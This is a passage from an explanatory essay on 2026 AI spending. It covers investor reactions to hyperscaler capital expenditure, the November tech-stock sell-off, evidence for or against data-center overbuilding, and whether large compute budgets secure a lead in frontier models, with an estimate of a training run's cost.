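Investors became harder to please during 2026. After the April results, Axios' *As AI spending surges, investors say* (2026) reported that investors had heard enough about AI from chief executives and wanted chief financial officers to explain the returns. In July, Alphabet announced that its cloud revenue had grown 82%, but investors focused more on its spending. Alphabet lost about half a trillion dollars of market value after its October results, while Microsoft's shares rose. Parekh thought this was because Microsoft had been a little more restrained.

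The whole market followed, and on November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The main index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The Nasdaq fell again on December 4, to 24,187, almost the same level as a month earlier.

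These falls show that investors expect less profit from AI than they did in September, or consider it riskier, but not that the companies have built too much. Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, mentions worries about returns, but also about financing and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. If politicians hold up new data centers, existing ones become scarcer. Shares can also fall because they were too expensive.

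Overbuilding would show up as idle servers, falling rents, canceled leases and write-offs. So far there is little sign of this. Contracts that Google Cloud has signed but not yet fulfilled nearly doubled in the first quarter, to over $460 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (2026). Rents for old H100 chips rose while the shares fell. But a contract brings in money only if the customer can pay. If low share prices made it harder for AI labs to raise money, the labs would rent fewer servers, which could help cause the surplus that investors fear.

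### Does the spending buy a lead in the AI race?

Dubach thinks that fear of competitors keeps the companies spending even when they are unsure of the returns. This is rational if the largest spender ends up with the best AI and a company that falls behind can't catch up. Events in 2026 don't fit these assumptions very well. Microsoft has some of the largest budgets in the world but has "fallen behind after leading early in the AI race", according to a report that Nusca (2026) quotes. Meta has greatly raised its spending without taking the lead, while Anthropic and OpenAI have built leading models largely on other companies' computers.

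Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms, more than additional computing, have driven the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each.

Training a leading model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $190 million in chip rental. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and reaches perhaps 40% of that speed in training, so the run would take about 69 million hours of chip time, at the October rent of $2.74 an hour. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the first quarter was $35.67 billion, or nearly $400 million a day. The training run would cost no more than Alphabet spends in half a day, and many companies could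 afford one.

But the training run is only the last step. Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, most of which fail. A company with more computing can try more ideas at once. It also needs computing to serve its users, and a lab that can't do so earns less money for the next round of research. Kaplan has inside knowledge of only one company's training runs, and scale may matter more at Google, which has far more computing of its own.

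The spending therefore seems to limit who can build frontier models less through the price of a model than through access to computing. A lab without its own data centers has to find a company willing to rent to it, and that company is often a competitor. Anthropic is the largest customer of Elon Musk's SpaceXSI, according to Parekh, and SpaceXSI also develops AI models. While computing is scarce, even a very rich customer may not get all it wants. In June, Nusca reported that Google had told Meta it couldn't provide as much AI capacity as Meta wanted, though Meta was planning to spend at least $125 billion that year.
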